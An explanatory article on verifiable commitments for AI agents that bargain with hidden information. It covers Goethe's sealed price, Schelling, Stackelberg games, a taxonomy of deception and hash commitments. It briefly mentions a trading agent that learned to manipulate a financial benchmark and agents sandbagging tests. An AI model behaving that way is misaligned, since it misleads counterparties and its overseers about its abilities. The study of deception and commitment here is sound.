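# Verifiable commitments for AI agents in hidden-information interactions

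## What it means to commit to something hidden

A verifiable commitment is a promise, or a record of a choice, that other parties can check instead of taking it on trust. Such commitments matter for AI agents, which are programs, now usually built on language models, that choose and carry out actions for someone. When these agents negotiate, trade or play against one another, each often has information that the other cannot see. Tools from cryptography, secure hardware and record-keeping let an agent fix a hidden choice or piece of information in advance and later prove that it kept to it, sometimes without ever revealing it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, covers when other parties should believe a commitment and how it changes their behaviour.

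### Goethe's sealed note

In January 1797 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe offered his epic poem *Hermann and Dorothea* to the Berlin publisher Vieweg on terms that *Goethe's Second-Price Auction* (Moldovanu and Tietzel, 1998) reconstructs from letters of the time. Goethe wrote the fee he wanted on a note, sealed it and gave it to Karl August Böttiger, the headmaster of the Weimar grammar school. Vieweg had to make an offer without knowing this fee. If he offered less, Goethe would take the note back unopened and the negotiation would end. If he offered more, Böttiger would open the note and Vieweg would pay only the fee written there.

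Vieweg's offer therefore decided whether he got the poem, but not what he paid for it. Suppose the note read 1,000 talers and the rights were worth 1,400 to him. He would pay 1,000 if he offered 1,400, and an offer of 900 would only lose him the poem. So he had good reason to offer exactly what the poem was worth to him, and Goethe would learn that number. Goethe would have learned less by posting a price openly, since Vieweg would only have had to say yes or no. Moldovanu and Tietzel think Goethe wanted this information. Germany had no copyright, pirate printers copied whatever sold well, and publishers kept their print runs and sales secret. Goethe complained years later that the publisher always knew his profit while the author was "totally in the dark".

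The note said 1,000 talers, three or four times the usual rate for a popular author. Böttiger warned Vieweg in a letter that he could not bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or, which was exactly 1,000 talers, and Vieweg offered that amount. Goethe got his price, and the leak cost him no money, but he learned nothing about what the poem was worth to Vieweg.

Böttiger's role was to stop Goethe from changing his price. If Goethe had kept the note in his own desk, he could have read an offer of 1,400 and written a new note demanding 1,390. Vieweg could foresee this and would have bid low. If Goethe had announced his price instead, nobody could have doubted it, but he would have lost the secrecy he needed to get the information he was after. Moldovanu and Tietzel raise the problem in a footnote: if the price is secret, "what is to stop the seller from reneging?" A neutral holder solves this problem by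 keeping the note both unchanged and unread, but Böttiger only kept it unchanged.

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell the story (in their version, Böttiger is Goethe's personal lawyer) to show how much a go-between must do to be trustworthy. Without a go-between, people ordinarily commit by declaring the terms publicly, which can reveal a lot. For example, a buyer who knows what a seller believes about demand can work backwards from the seller's best price to the seller's costs, which may be a trade secret. The paper replaces the go-between with cryptography, under standard assumptions about which computations are infeasible.

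Goethe never explained his scheme, and Zheng offers a rival reading of it in *Goethe's secret reserve price*. Zheng points out that if Vieweg simply knew what the poem was worth to him, his best bid should have been the same with or without the leak. Zheng suggests that Vieweg could instead have learned something about the poem's quality from the price. Goethe knew more about that quality, and a posted price might have made a wary publisher think less of the poem. Keeping the price secret avoided this, but Vieweg then had to bid without that information, perhaps too low for a sale that would have suited both men, which gave Böttiger a motive to leak the price. Zheng constructs a more elaborate scheme in which knowing the seller's secret would not change the buyer's bid, so a go-between would have nothing worth leaking. On either reading, Goethe needed a price that he could not alter and that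 Vieweg could not see.

### What agents know and say

Two programs bargaining over a delivery contract can be in the same position as Goethe and Vieweg. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that decide independently, may keep private information, and affect one another through messages or a shared environment. *Private information* is a fact that one party knows and another does not, such as Vieweg's estimate of what the poem would earn. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, such as "accept the first offer under 52 euros".

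Private information does harm even when nobody lies. An agent selling something without knowing how much the buyer would pay must weigh a higher price against a greater risk of refusal. Sometimes the two sides make incompatible demands and lose a deal that both would have preferred to no deal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that this failure comes from incentives, not a lack of ability, so more capable agents will not necessarily do better.

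Just telling the other side often doesn't solve the problem. *Cheap talk* consists of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Sobel (2019) explains in *Lying and Deception in Games* that cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender gives the same message whatever it knows and the receiver ignores it. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the message carries no information and the receiver would ignore any other message too. Better equilibria may exist, but the messages themselves don't guarantee that the parties will reach one.

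### Two meanings of "commitment"

In cryptography, a commitment is a short message that fixes a hidden value and lets its sender reveal the value later in a way that others can check. *Opening* the commitment means revealing the value together with the data needed to check it. A commitment must be *binding*, meaning that the sender cannot swap the value for another, and *hiding*, meaning that the message reveals nothing useful about the value. Goethe relied on Böttiger to keep his price both fixed and secret.

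In game theory, by contrast, an actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or costly (Hammond et al.). The commitment is *credible* when others believe that the actor will follow through. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. If he then paid $17,000, the forfeit would bring his total to $22,000, so he would rather walk away. A seller who sees the bet knows this, so she can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

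Nothing in that example is hidden. Schelling insists that the buyer has to make the bet plain to the seller, or he has given up his freedom for nothing.

A cryptographic commitment can prove that an agent fixed a statement in advance, but it does not by itself make a promise credible. Suppose a buying agent seals the sentence "I will not pay more than 16,000", sends the sealed message to the seller and opens it a week later. The seller can then be sure that the agent fixed that sentence before the bargaining began. But the seal did not prevent the agent from paying 17,000 in the meantime or penalize it for doing so, and until the agent opened the message, the seller could not read the limit that was meant to influence her.

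Canetti and colleagues say that the cryptographic commitment in their protocol is "not to be confused with the game-theoretic notion of commitment", even though their protocol uses the first to implement the second. This works because the sealed terms determine the outcome. Any departure from them is detected, and the paper assumes that detected departures can be punished. An agent that expects no punishment could cheat, fail the check and keep the proceeds.

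Secrecy can also undercut game-theoretic commitments. Negotiators often commit by staking their reputation, and Schelling observed that this works only if the public can learn both the first offer and the final outcome. He also saw that the buyer's bet with a third party is vulnerable, because the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. An opponent can always try to talk to whoever holds a commitment, as Vieweg did with Böttiger.

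### A choice, a fact or a policy

How much a sealed message achieves depends on what is inside it. The easiest thing to seal is a choice already made. For example, suppose two agents have each decided what to bid for the same hour of computing time. Their messages won't arrive at the same instant, so the agent that sends second could read an unsealed first bid and add a cent. Fixing the value is enough in this case because the number is the entire choice.

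A private fact is different, because it is true or false regardless of the message. Suppose a selling agent sends a buying agent a sealed message stating that it has 500 units in stock, and opens the message later. Opening it proves that the seller hasn't changed the figure, but not that the stock exists. The buyer needs some other evidence for that, equivalent to Schelling's examples of a doctor who can vouch for a person's health or a reputable firm that has audited the books.

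An agent may also hide a policy for its future actions. Suppose a buying agent plans to raise its offer by one euro each round and stop at 52. It wants the selling agent to believe that a stopping point exists without learning where it is. Sealing the text of the rule prevents the buying agent from changing that text later, but it doesn't guarantee that the program answering later messages will follow the rule. An agent built on a language model might not follow a written description of its own policy.

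### Deception and its four forms

Accounts of deception differ on whether it requires intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a formal definition that requires it. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the first agent does not share that belief. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception by its effects, without requiring intention. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the signaller's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits, or could benefit, the signaller.

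The second approach works better here because the other party to a negotiation can examine messages, records and outcomes but not motives. It also covers agents that nobody meant to make deceptive. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent that pursued only profit and learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about market conditions.

Chen and colleagues count an error as deception only if it fits the pattern of a strategy: it becomes more likely the more it benefits the agent making it, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver does. These conditions keep a definition based on effects from treating every lucky mistake as deception. The test seems reasonable for a pattern of behaviour, but it needs many interactions and will rarely settle a single case.

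The two definitions also differ on claims that are true by accident. Suppose a selling agent believes it has 300 units and claims 500, but because of a delivery it has not noticed, it does have 500. The claim satisfies Chen and colleagues' condition on beliefs, because the buyer now believes something that the seller does not. It fails the 2023 definition, because the buyer's belief is true. The claim would also pass a check against the warehouse records, which is the kind of check that verification tools provide. Here, *deception* will therefore mean that one agent, by words or actions, leads another to a false belief on which it acts, to the first agent's actual or potential advantage.

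Authors often sort deceptions by technique. For example, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing the hidden-role game *Among Us*, lists falsifying a claim, hiding information, and speaking in a way that invites a false belief. Sorting by what the deceiver misrepresents is more useful for judging commitment tools, because each tool locks in or checks a particular thing. This gives four forms of deception.

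*Switching* means changing a hidden choice after seeing what the other side did. Goethe could have done it by rewriting his note, and the second bidder for the computing time does it by adding a cent. An agent can switch without saying anything false, because the victim's mistake is believing that the choice was already fixed.

A *false report* misstates a private fact, which is close to what Sobel calls a lie. In Sobel's model, a message's accepted meaning is a set of possible states of the world, and the message is a lie if the actual state is not in that set. Saying that a warehouse holds "between 400 and 600 units" is therefore a lie if it holds 300, but not if it holds 500. Agents can also make false reports through their actions. An agent that deliberately performs badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, misreports its own ability.

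A *broken promise* is announcing one action and taking another. This form of deception is harder to define because, when the agent makes the promise, there is no outside fact to check it against. Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay twenty, and whose seller knows it, but who says he is resolved not to pay more than sixteen. If the seller gives in, Schelling asked, was he fooled, or was he convinced of the truth? The buyer himself may not have known what he would have done if the seller had refused. The definition used here requires only that the other side relied on the announcement, that the agent then did something else, and that the agent stood to gain from being believed.

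*Selective disclosure* means misleading someone by choosing which true things to reveal. Suppose a supplier's agent holds five test reports on a component, three good and two bad, and sends only the good ones. Each report it sends is genuine and accurate, so checking them one by one finds nothing wrong. Sobel would call the message true but not the whole truth.

Withholding information is not deceptive in itself, and the tools are partly meant to keep some things private. Vieweg knew there was a price he could not see and had no false belief about it. The buyer of the component is misled only if it believes the three reports are the only ones.

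## When a commitment changes what others do

The house buyer in Schelling's example gained by making one of his own options too expensive to use. Having more options usually helps, but Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". In his explanation, if a seller would accept $16,000 and a buyer would pay $20,000, both would prefer any price in between to no sale. Each side knows that the other would concede if it had to, and will itself concede only if it expects the other to stand firm. A side that has visibly lost the power to concede therefore gets a better price.

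He described the tactic with a phrase from accident law. If a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and lets the other driver see it, the other driver has the "last clear chance" to avoid a crash and has to yield.

Another of Schelling's devices was to bargain through a representative with fixed instructions. Suppose a board authorizes its buyer to spend up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer's inability to offer more helps the company. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could serve as commitment devices of this kind, carrying out actions under complex conditions. But an agent's owner can often rewrite its instructions in seconds, so the other side would need evidence that the owner can't do so during the negotiation.

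### A game with a leader and a follower

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied a market in which two firms each choose how much to produce. He argued that a firm benefits if it can commit to a quantity in advance. If one firm has committed to producing a lot, its rival does best to produce less, because otherwise the price would collapse. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) describes Stackelberg's model as perhaps the first model of commitment.

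Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, analyses a small game of this type. The leader is the agent that may be able to commit, and the follower responds. S stands for Stackelberg and C for Cournot, whose model had both firms choosing at once. The batch sizes in the table are one way to picture the choices. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays S (small batch) | Follower plays C (ordinary batch) |
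|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S (large batch)** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C (ordinary batch)** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose both agents choose at the same time. Whatever the follower does, the leader earns one point more from an ordinary batch, 6 instead of 5 or 4 instead of 3. The follower can work this out, so it expects the leader to choose an ordinary batch. Choosing a small batch would then give the follower 3, and choosing an ordinary one would give it 4. Both agents therefore choose an ordinary batch (C) and get 4 each, which is the only equilibrium.

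Now suppose the leader commits to S and the follower sees this before choosing. The follower would get 2 from a small batch and 1 from an ordinary one, so it makes a small batch, and the leader gets 5. The leader has gained a point by giving up the action that was better for it whichever batch size the follower chose. The follower has lost two points, so their combined payoff has fallen from 8 to 7.

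An announcement alone would not achieve this. If the follower believed it and made a small batch, the leader could earn 6 by making an ordinary batch after all. The follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the announcement.

The leader can do even better by committing to odds instead of a single action. Suppose it commits to a device that picks S slightly more than half the time, and the follower sees the odds but not the pick. A small batch is still the follower's better reply. The leader now averages almost 5.5 and the follower about 2.5, so both do better than if the leader committed to S alone. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a leader who can commit to odds always does at least as well as in the simultaneous game.

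But the follower can't learn the odds from a single move. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that models of security patrols avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker watches the defender many times before acting. An agent that meets its counterpart only once would have to prove its odds another way.

### When the follower might misread the move

So far the follower has seen the leader's move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is right 99 times in 100. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always makes a large batch. In such an equilibrium the follower's expectations would be correct, so it would be certain that the batch was large. If the report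 read "ordinary", the follower would assume an error and make a small batch anyway. But if the follower ignores the report, the leader does better to make an ordinary batch and collect 6.

Suppose instead that the leader always makes an ordinary batch. The follower then dismisses any report of a large batch as an error and makes an ordinary batch too. Neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the only one in *pure strategies*, which are strategies without randomness. Each agent gets 4 points, the same outcome as when they move simultaneously.

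Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out *mixed strategies*, in which agents randomize. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for this equilibrium that also fit the batch game. If the report is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always makes a small batch after a "large" report, and makes one with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after an "ordinary" report.

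With 1% noise, the leader would make an average of 9,900 large batches and 100 ordinary ones in 10,000 rounds. These rare ordinary batches give the follower a reason to pay attention to the report. About 99 of the large batches would be misreported as "ordinary", and about 99 of the ordinary ones would be reported correctly. An "ordinary" report is therefore right half the time, which makes the follower indifferent between its two replies. The follower makes a small batch after about 49% of these reports, just often enough to make the leader indifferent too. The leader averages about 4.99 points and the follower about 2.01.

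Even with 10% noise the leader would average about 4.88. Turocy finds that this kind of equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time. (It also exists if the report is right at most a quarter of the time, since the follower can read a mostly wrong report backwards.)

At 1% noise the game has both of these equilibria and a third, in which the leader rarely plays S, so the theory does not predict which one real players would reach. Huck and Müller tested this with economics students, who played five rounds of a game with the same structure and never met the same opponent twice. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the signal on the outside was true or false. The follower received the sealed envelope, made a choice, and only then opened it.

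In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, no leader chooses S. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. The students played for small sums, but they moved further from this equilibrium as they gained experience.

Other models suggest that commitment can survive imperfect observation. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that when the noise is small, at least one noise-free outcome generally survives, approximately, in games with more players. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studied contests in which the second mover can pay for a more precise signal, and found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Slight noise therefore seems a weak reason to expect commitments to fail,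 though it makes the result depend on which equilibrium the players expect.

### When the follower can check only afterwards

Suppose the leader commits to a batch in a sealed message and opens it only after the follower has chosen. The follower learns nothing from the sealed message, just as it would learn nothing from a report that is right half the time, so the leader cannot use it to influence the follower. The leader does best to seal C, and both agents get 4. As Conitzer notes, when nobody can observe an action in advance, the equilibrium of the simultaneous game is the more natural prediction.

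A leader that hides its commitment therefore gives up the first mover's advantage. The seal still prevents the leader from switching its choice, as it did for the agents bidding for computing time. In the batch game, the follower would prefer a sealed choice to an open commitment to S, because the follower gets 4 instead of 2.

A later check can influence the follower if failing it carries a large enough penalty. Suppose the leader announces a large batch and agrees to forfeit a sum, such as a deposit, if an inspection shows that it made an ordinary one. Making the large batch lowers the leader's payoff by one point whatever the follower does. If the inspection always catches a breach, any forfeit above one point makes the large batch the leader's better choice. If it catches only half the breaches, the forfeit must exceed two points.

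The follower can then predict a large batch without seeing it. But the follower must know about the forfeit before choosing, just as Schelling's seller had to know about the bet. If the follower could be mistaken about whether the forfeit existed, Bagwell's problem would return, because a leader whose follower assumed there was a forfeit would do better to skip it and make an ordinary batch.

### Deals that fail without commitment

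Commitment lets one agent profit at the other's expense in the batch game, but it can also make possible a deal that both want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when they could settle and avoid the costs of war. In his example, two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

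One obstacle is private information. If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. They could correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Their claims are cheap talk, because if one state demanded less whenever its rival claimed to be willing to fight, every rival would make that claim. A signal is informative only if sending it has a downside that might deter a weaker or less determined state. Mobilizing troops can be such a signal, but it also raises the risk of war.

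Fearon gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Japan's chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of winning if his forces attacked immediately, while Russian leaders thought their own victory almost certain. Japan could not simply announce that its army was better than the Russians thought, because they had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have been more informative but could have made the plan less likely to work, so Japan needed a way to prove its strength without revealing the plan.

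Fearon calls the other main obstacle a *commitment problem*, which can arise even when neither side has private information. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of future cooperation can't secure the promise either, because a successful ambush kills the other person.

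The same problem can arise in the $100 dispute. Suppose whichever state attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either state, after the $20 cost, and no split of $100 gives both that much. An even split would still be better for both than a war in which neither had the advantage of striking first, but each would be tempted to break the agreement by attacking. Sharing more information would not help, since both states already know all the numbers. They need something that prevents or punishes a first strike.

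Fearon doubts that many wars have such a stark cause. Even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in the advantage of striking first did not reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages leave fewer acceptable settlements and so make other obstacles harder to overcome.

Everyday business depends on commitment too. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the "right to be sued" among the privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to face a similar difficulty. Their owners can create them remotely and delete them easily, so by default other parties may have little reason to trust the agents.

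### Threats and extortion

The ability to commit also makes threats more effective. Suppose the follower moves first in the batch game, and the leader has bound itself to a rule for responding. If the follower makes a small batch, the leader will make an ordinary one. If the follower makes an ordinary batch, the leader will make a large one and flood the market. The follower gets 3 by making a small batch and 1 by making an ordinary one, so it makes the small one. The leader then gets 6, more than it could get by committing to a single action.

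If the follower refused, carrying out the threat would leave the leader with 3 points instead of 4. In Schelling's account, the maker of this type of threat has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the event. The maker gains only if the other side believes the threat and complies. This differs from warning a competitor about a price cut that one would want to make anyway.

Extortion often requires a credible promise as well as a threat. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better if the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. They call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it supports both cooperation and coercion. A tool that guarantees delivery after payment could serve an honest supplier or a ransomware operator.

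Being able to prove one's actions can also attract threats. Schelling noted that a compulsory secret ballot is a nuisance to a voter who wants to sell his vote but protects one who fears coercion, because nobody can check how either voted. An agent that can prove every choice it made lacks this protection, since an extortionist can demand the proof.

Schelling's other defences depend on acting before the threat is made. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock, so threatening the driver was pointless. Being known to be out of reach when a threat would arrive may also deter it. But once the other side has committed itself to a threat, being unable to comply or receive messages only makes the harm more likely.

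### Races to commit first

The follower in the batch game can protect itself by committing to an ordinary batch before the leader commits to a large one. The leader would then get 3 from a large batch or 4 from an ordinary one, so it would make an ordinary batch, and the follower would also get 4. Each agent therefore wants to commit first. If both commit before learning what the other has done, the leader makes a large batch and the follower an ordinary one. The leader then gets 3 and the follower gets 1, which is the worst result for both.

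Schelling described the same problem in an imaginary society where the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. If people bargain face to face, the first firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter, two binding offers can cross in the post and leave both sides committed to incompatible terms. Someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because nobody else's commitment can deter him from making his own.

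Hammond and colleagues use Daniel Kokotajlo's term "commitment race" for situations in which actors may make incompatible commitments. They add that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. This gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents, even though doing so makes mistakes harder to correct. Their historical example is the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

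Keeping a human involved does not guarantee safety either. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The system's operators had one minute to override it but trusted its output.

Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting the use of binding commitments in high-stakes settings and designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. But if an agent can easily revise a commitment, others have less reason to believe it. Hammond and colleagues also recommend unique identifiers for agents, so that agents can build reputations without special commitment devices. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to absorb the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards.

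### Safe Pareto improvements

Another proposal would reduce the damage when commitments clash. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements* for people who act through representatives and cannot assign probabilities to what those representatives will do. The people change their representatives' instructions in a way that guarantees everyone a result at least as good as the original instructions would have produced.

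*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory. They could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each party as likely to get the territory as it would have been in the war, so a stronger party would keep its advantage. With Fearon's numbers and even odds, each party would expect $50 instead of $30, because neither would pay for a war.

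DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the idea to people who do have beliefs about how the other side will act. In their model, each person submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. They illustrate it with two AI assistants arranging a meeting in one of three slots. The first person values slot 1 at 3 and the other slots at 1 each, while the second values slot 2 at 3 and the others at 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its own client's favourite slot because it expects the other to give in.

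A renegotiating program first works out what would happen under both sides' original programs. If they would clash, and the other program also accepts the same alternative, both switch to it. Here they would switch to slot 3, which gives each person a payoff of 1. Each would have got the same payoff by accepting the other's favourite slot, so this fallback does not reward the other side for holding out. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each person always prefers a program that will renegotiate at least this far.

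The result has demanding conditions. Each program must be able to read the other's code exactly and confirm that it follows the renegotiation procedure. Both programs must choose the same alternative for a given clash, and each must be certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Agents that run on private computers would first need a way to show which program they are using.

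Private information is a problem in the lottery example too. Before the two parties can replace a war with a lottery, they have to agree on who would probably have won. If both are certain of victory, as in Fearon's example, no lottery will look fair to both.

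## Hash commitments to a hidden choice

Two programs can use a *hash function* in place of the person who held Goethe's note. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a hash that looks unrelated. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit hashes.

According to *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, a good hash function should make three tasks infeasible. The first is finding a message that produces a given hash, and a function that prevents this has *preimage resistance*. The second is finding another message with the same hash as a given message. The third is finding any two messages that share a hash. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are more possible messages than hashes, but a function with *collision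 resistance* makes them too hard to find. Finding any matching pair is easier than matching a particular hash, just as a crowd is more likely to contain two people with the same birthday than someone who shares yours. NIST rates SHA-256 at 256 bits of strength for preimages and 128 for collisions, so an attacker would need roughly 2^256 attempts to find a preimage and 2^128 to find a collision.

### Sealing a price

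Suppose a selling agent wants to use Goethe's scheme with a secret minimum price of 640, on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

1. The selling agent draws a random number r, called a *salt*, and keeps it secret.
2. It computes h = H(r, m), where H is the hash function and m is the price, and sends h to the buying agent.
3. The buying agent sends its offer, say 700.
4. The selling agent opens the commitment by sending r and m.
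5. The buying agent computes H(r, m) itself and checks that the result is h.

If the check succeeds, the buyer pays 640. The agents sent their messages one after another, but each chose its number without knowing the other's. Game theorists would call these choices simultaneous. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) explains that the term means the choices are independent, not that they happen at the same time.

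The salt is necessary because there are so few possible prices. Without it, the buying agent could hash every number from 1 to 1,000, compare the results with h and find 640 in a fraction of a second. With a salt of 128 random bits, the agent would also have to guess the salt, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine computing a billion billion hashes per second would need about ten trillion years to try every salt with a single price.

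The salt must stay secret until the opening, unlike the salts that websites often store openly beside hashed passwords. It must also be new each time. If the selling agent reused its salt in its next negotiation, the buying agent would already know it and could find the new price in 1,000 trials. A 20-bit salt would be too short, because it would require about a billion trials, which is easy for a computer. An agent should therefore get its salt from a proper random number generator rather than have a language model make one up.

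The format matters too. If the program simply joins the salt and the price into one string of digits, a salt ending in 12 with a price of 345 can give the same string as a salt ending in 123 with a price of 45. The seller could then open the commitment to either price. Giving the salt a fixed length prevents this.

### Binding and hiding

Binding depends on collision resistance. To be able to open h as either 640 or 690, the seller would have to find, before sending h, two salts r and r′ for which H(r, 640) = H(r′, 690), which is a collision. If it has already sent an honest commitment to 640, finding an unrelated collision won't help, because it would need a different message that hashes to h.

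Hiding depends on the salt being unpredictable and on the hash revealing nothing about the price. Preimage resistance alone does not guarantee the second condition. If H were altered to append the last digit of the price to each hash, recovering the whole message would still be infeasible, but every commitment would leak a digit. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) drew a similar distinction between functions that are merely hard to reverse and "completely secure" ones, which give no better than an even chance of guessing whether the input was odd or even. He warned that completely secure functions might not exist.

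Analyses of hash commitments often treat H as a truly random function, an idealization called the *random oracle model*. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, uses it to bound an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the buyer knows that the price is one of two numbers and tries q inputs to the hash function. With a 128-bit salt, the buyer can identify the right number with probability at most 1/2 + q/(2^128 − q). A seller who tries q inputs can open a commitment in two ways with probability at most (q² + 1)/2^n, where n is the length of the hash in bits.

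After a billion billion attempts, the buyer's advantage would be about 3 in 10^21, so a 128-bit salt is long enough. The seller's chance after as many attempts would be about 0.3% with a 128-bit hash, which is too high, but negligible with a 256-bit one.

Real hash functions are not random functions, so this proof supports the scheme's security in practice but does not guarantee it. Rotem mentions contrived schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function, though nobody has broken a natural scheme in this way. Halevi and Micali (1996), in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment*, avoid the random oracle model with a different scheme, which they prove secure assuming only that the hash function is collision resistant.

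No scheme can be both binding and hiding against someone with unlimited computing power. If a commitment can open to only one value, a receiver with that power could find it by trying every possibility, and if it can open to several, a sender with that power could find more than one of them. A designer can choose which property to protect unconditionally. Pedersen's commitment scheme hides the value perfectly, but its binding depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. This suits a trade secret that the sender may never reveal, because binding matters only until the opening, while the secret might need to stay hidden for decades.

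The assumptions behind these schemes can fail. NIST deprecated the hash function SHA-1 in 2011, and researchers at CWI and Google announced a full collision in 2017, according to SandboxAQ's *Hash functions*. AI models now find cryptographic weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports new attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither is a hash function, but agents that rely on commitments should still be able to switch to a new hash function.

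### Cheating without breaking the hash

When the two agents bid for an hour of computing time, the second could copy the first agent's h and submit it as its own commitment. After the first agent opens its commitment, the second could repeat the same r and m, matching a bid it had not seen when it committed. The agents can prevent this by including the bidder's name and the auction number in the hashed message, so that a copied commitment would open to the wrong name.

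With Pedersen's scheme, the second agent could even outbid the first. A commitment to m has the form g^r × k^m, where g and k are public. Multiplying it by k gives g^r × k^(m+1), which is a valid commitment to a bid one cent higher. The second agent doesn't know its own bid until the first agent opens, but it can then open its commitment using r and m + 1. Cryptographers call a scheme that prevents such tricks *non-malleable*. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) relies on non-malleable commitments when more than two parties toss a coin.

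An agent can also cheat by making many commitments. The seller in the price example could send 1,000 of them, one for each possible price, wait for the offer of 700 and open the one containing 700. The opening would pass the check because the seller never changed a sealed price. The buyer should accept only one commitment per negotiation. This rule is harder to enforce in an open market because, as Chung and colleagues point out, one user can use any number of pseudonyms.

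The seller might also send h after seeing the offer and claim that it came earlier. In Blum's protocol, the parties therefore sign their messages and repeat the numbers they are answering. If the buyer's signed offer quotes h, it proves that h came first, and neither agent needs a clock. But the agents may disagree about whether the opening arrived before its deadline, and they then need timestamps that both accept. Blum also set a five-year limit on bringing disputes to a judge, partly because he did not expect the secret numbers behind his scheme to stay secret for longer.

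### Refusing to open

After receiving an offer of 700, the selling agent may regret committing to a price of 640. It can't open the commitment as 690, but it can claim that its software crashed and the salt was lost, suggest starting again, and then commit to 690. Collision resistance prevents the seller from opening the commitment to a different price but can't force the seller to open it at all. The seller could even have sent a random string instead of a real hash.

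Blum's coin flip shows why a party might refuse to open a commitment. Blum imagined Alice and Bob, who have just divorced and live in different cities, tossing a coin by telephone to decide who gets the car. In a simple version, Alice picks a random bit, 0 or 1, and sends Bob a commitment to it. Bob replies with a bit of his own, and Alice opens hers. She gets the car if the bits differ, and Bob gets it if they match. Bob can't see Alice's bit before choosing and Alice can't change hers afterwards, so each has an even chance as long as Alice opens her bit. But she learns the result first, so she can refuse to open it when she has lost.

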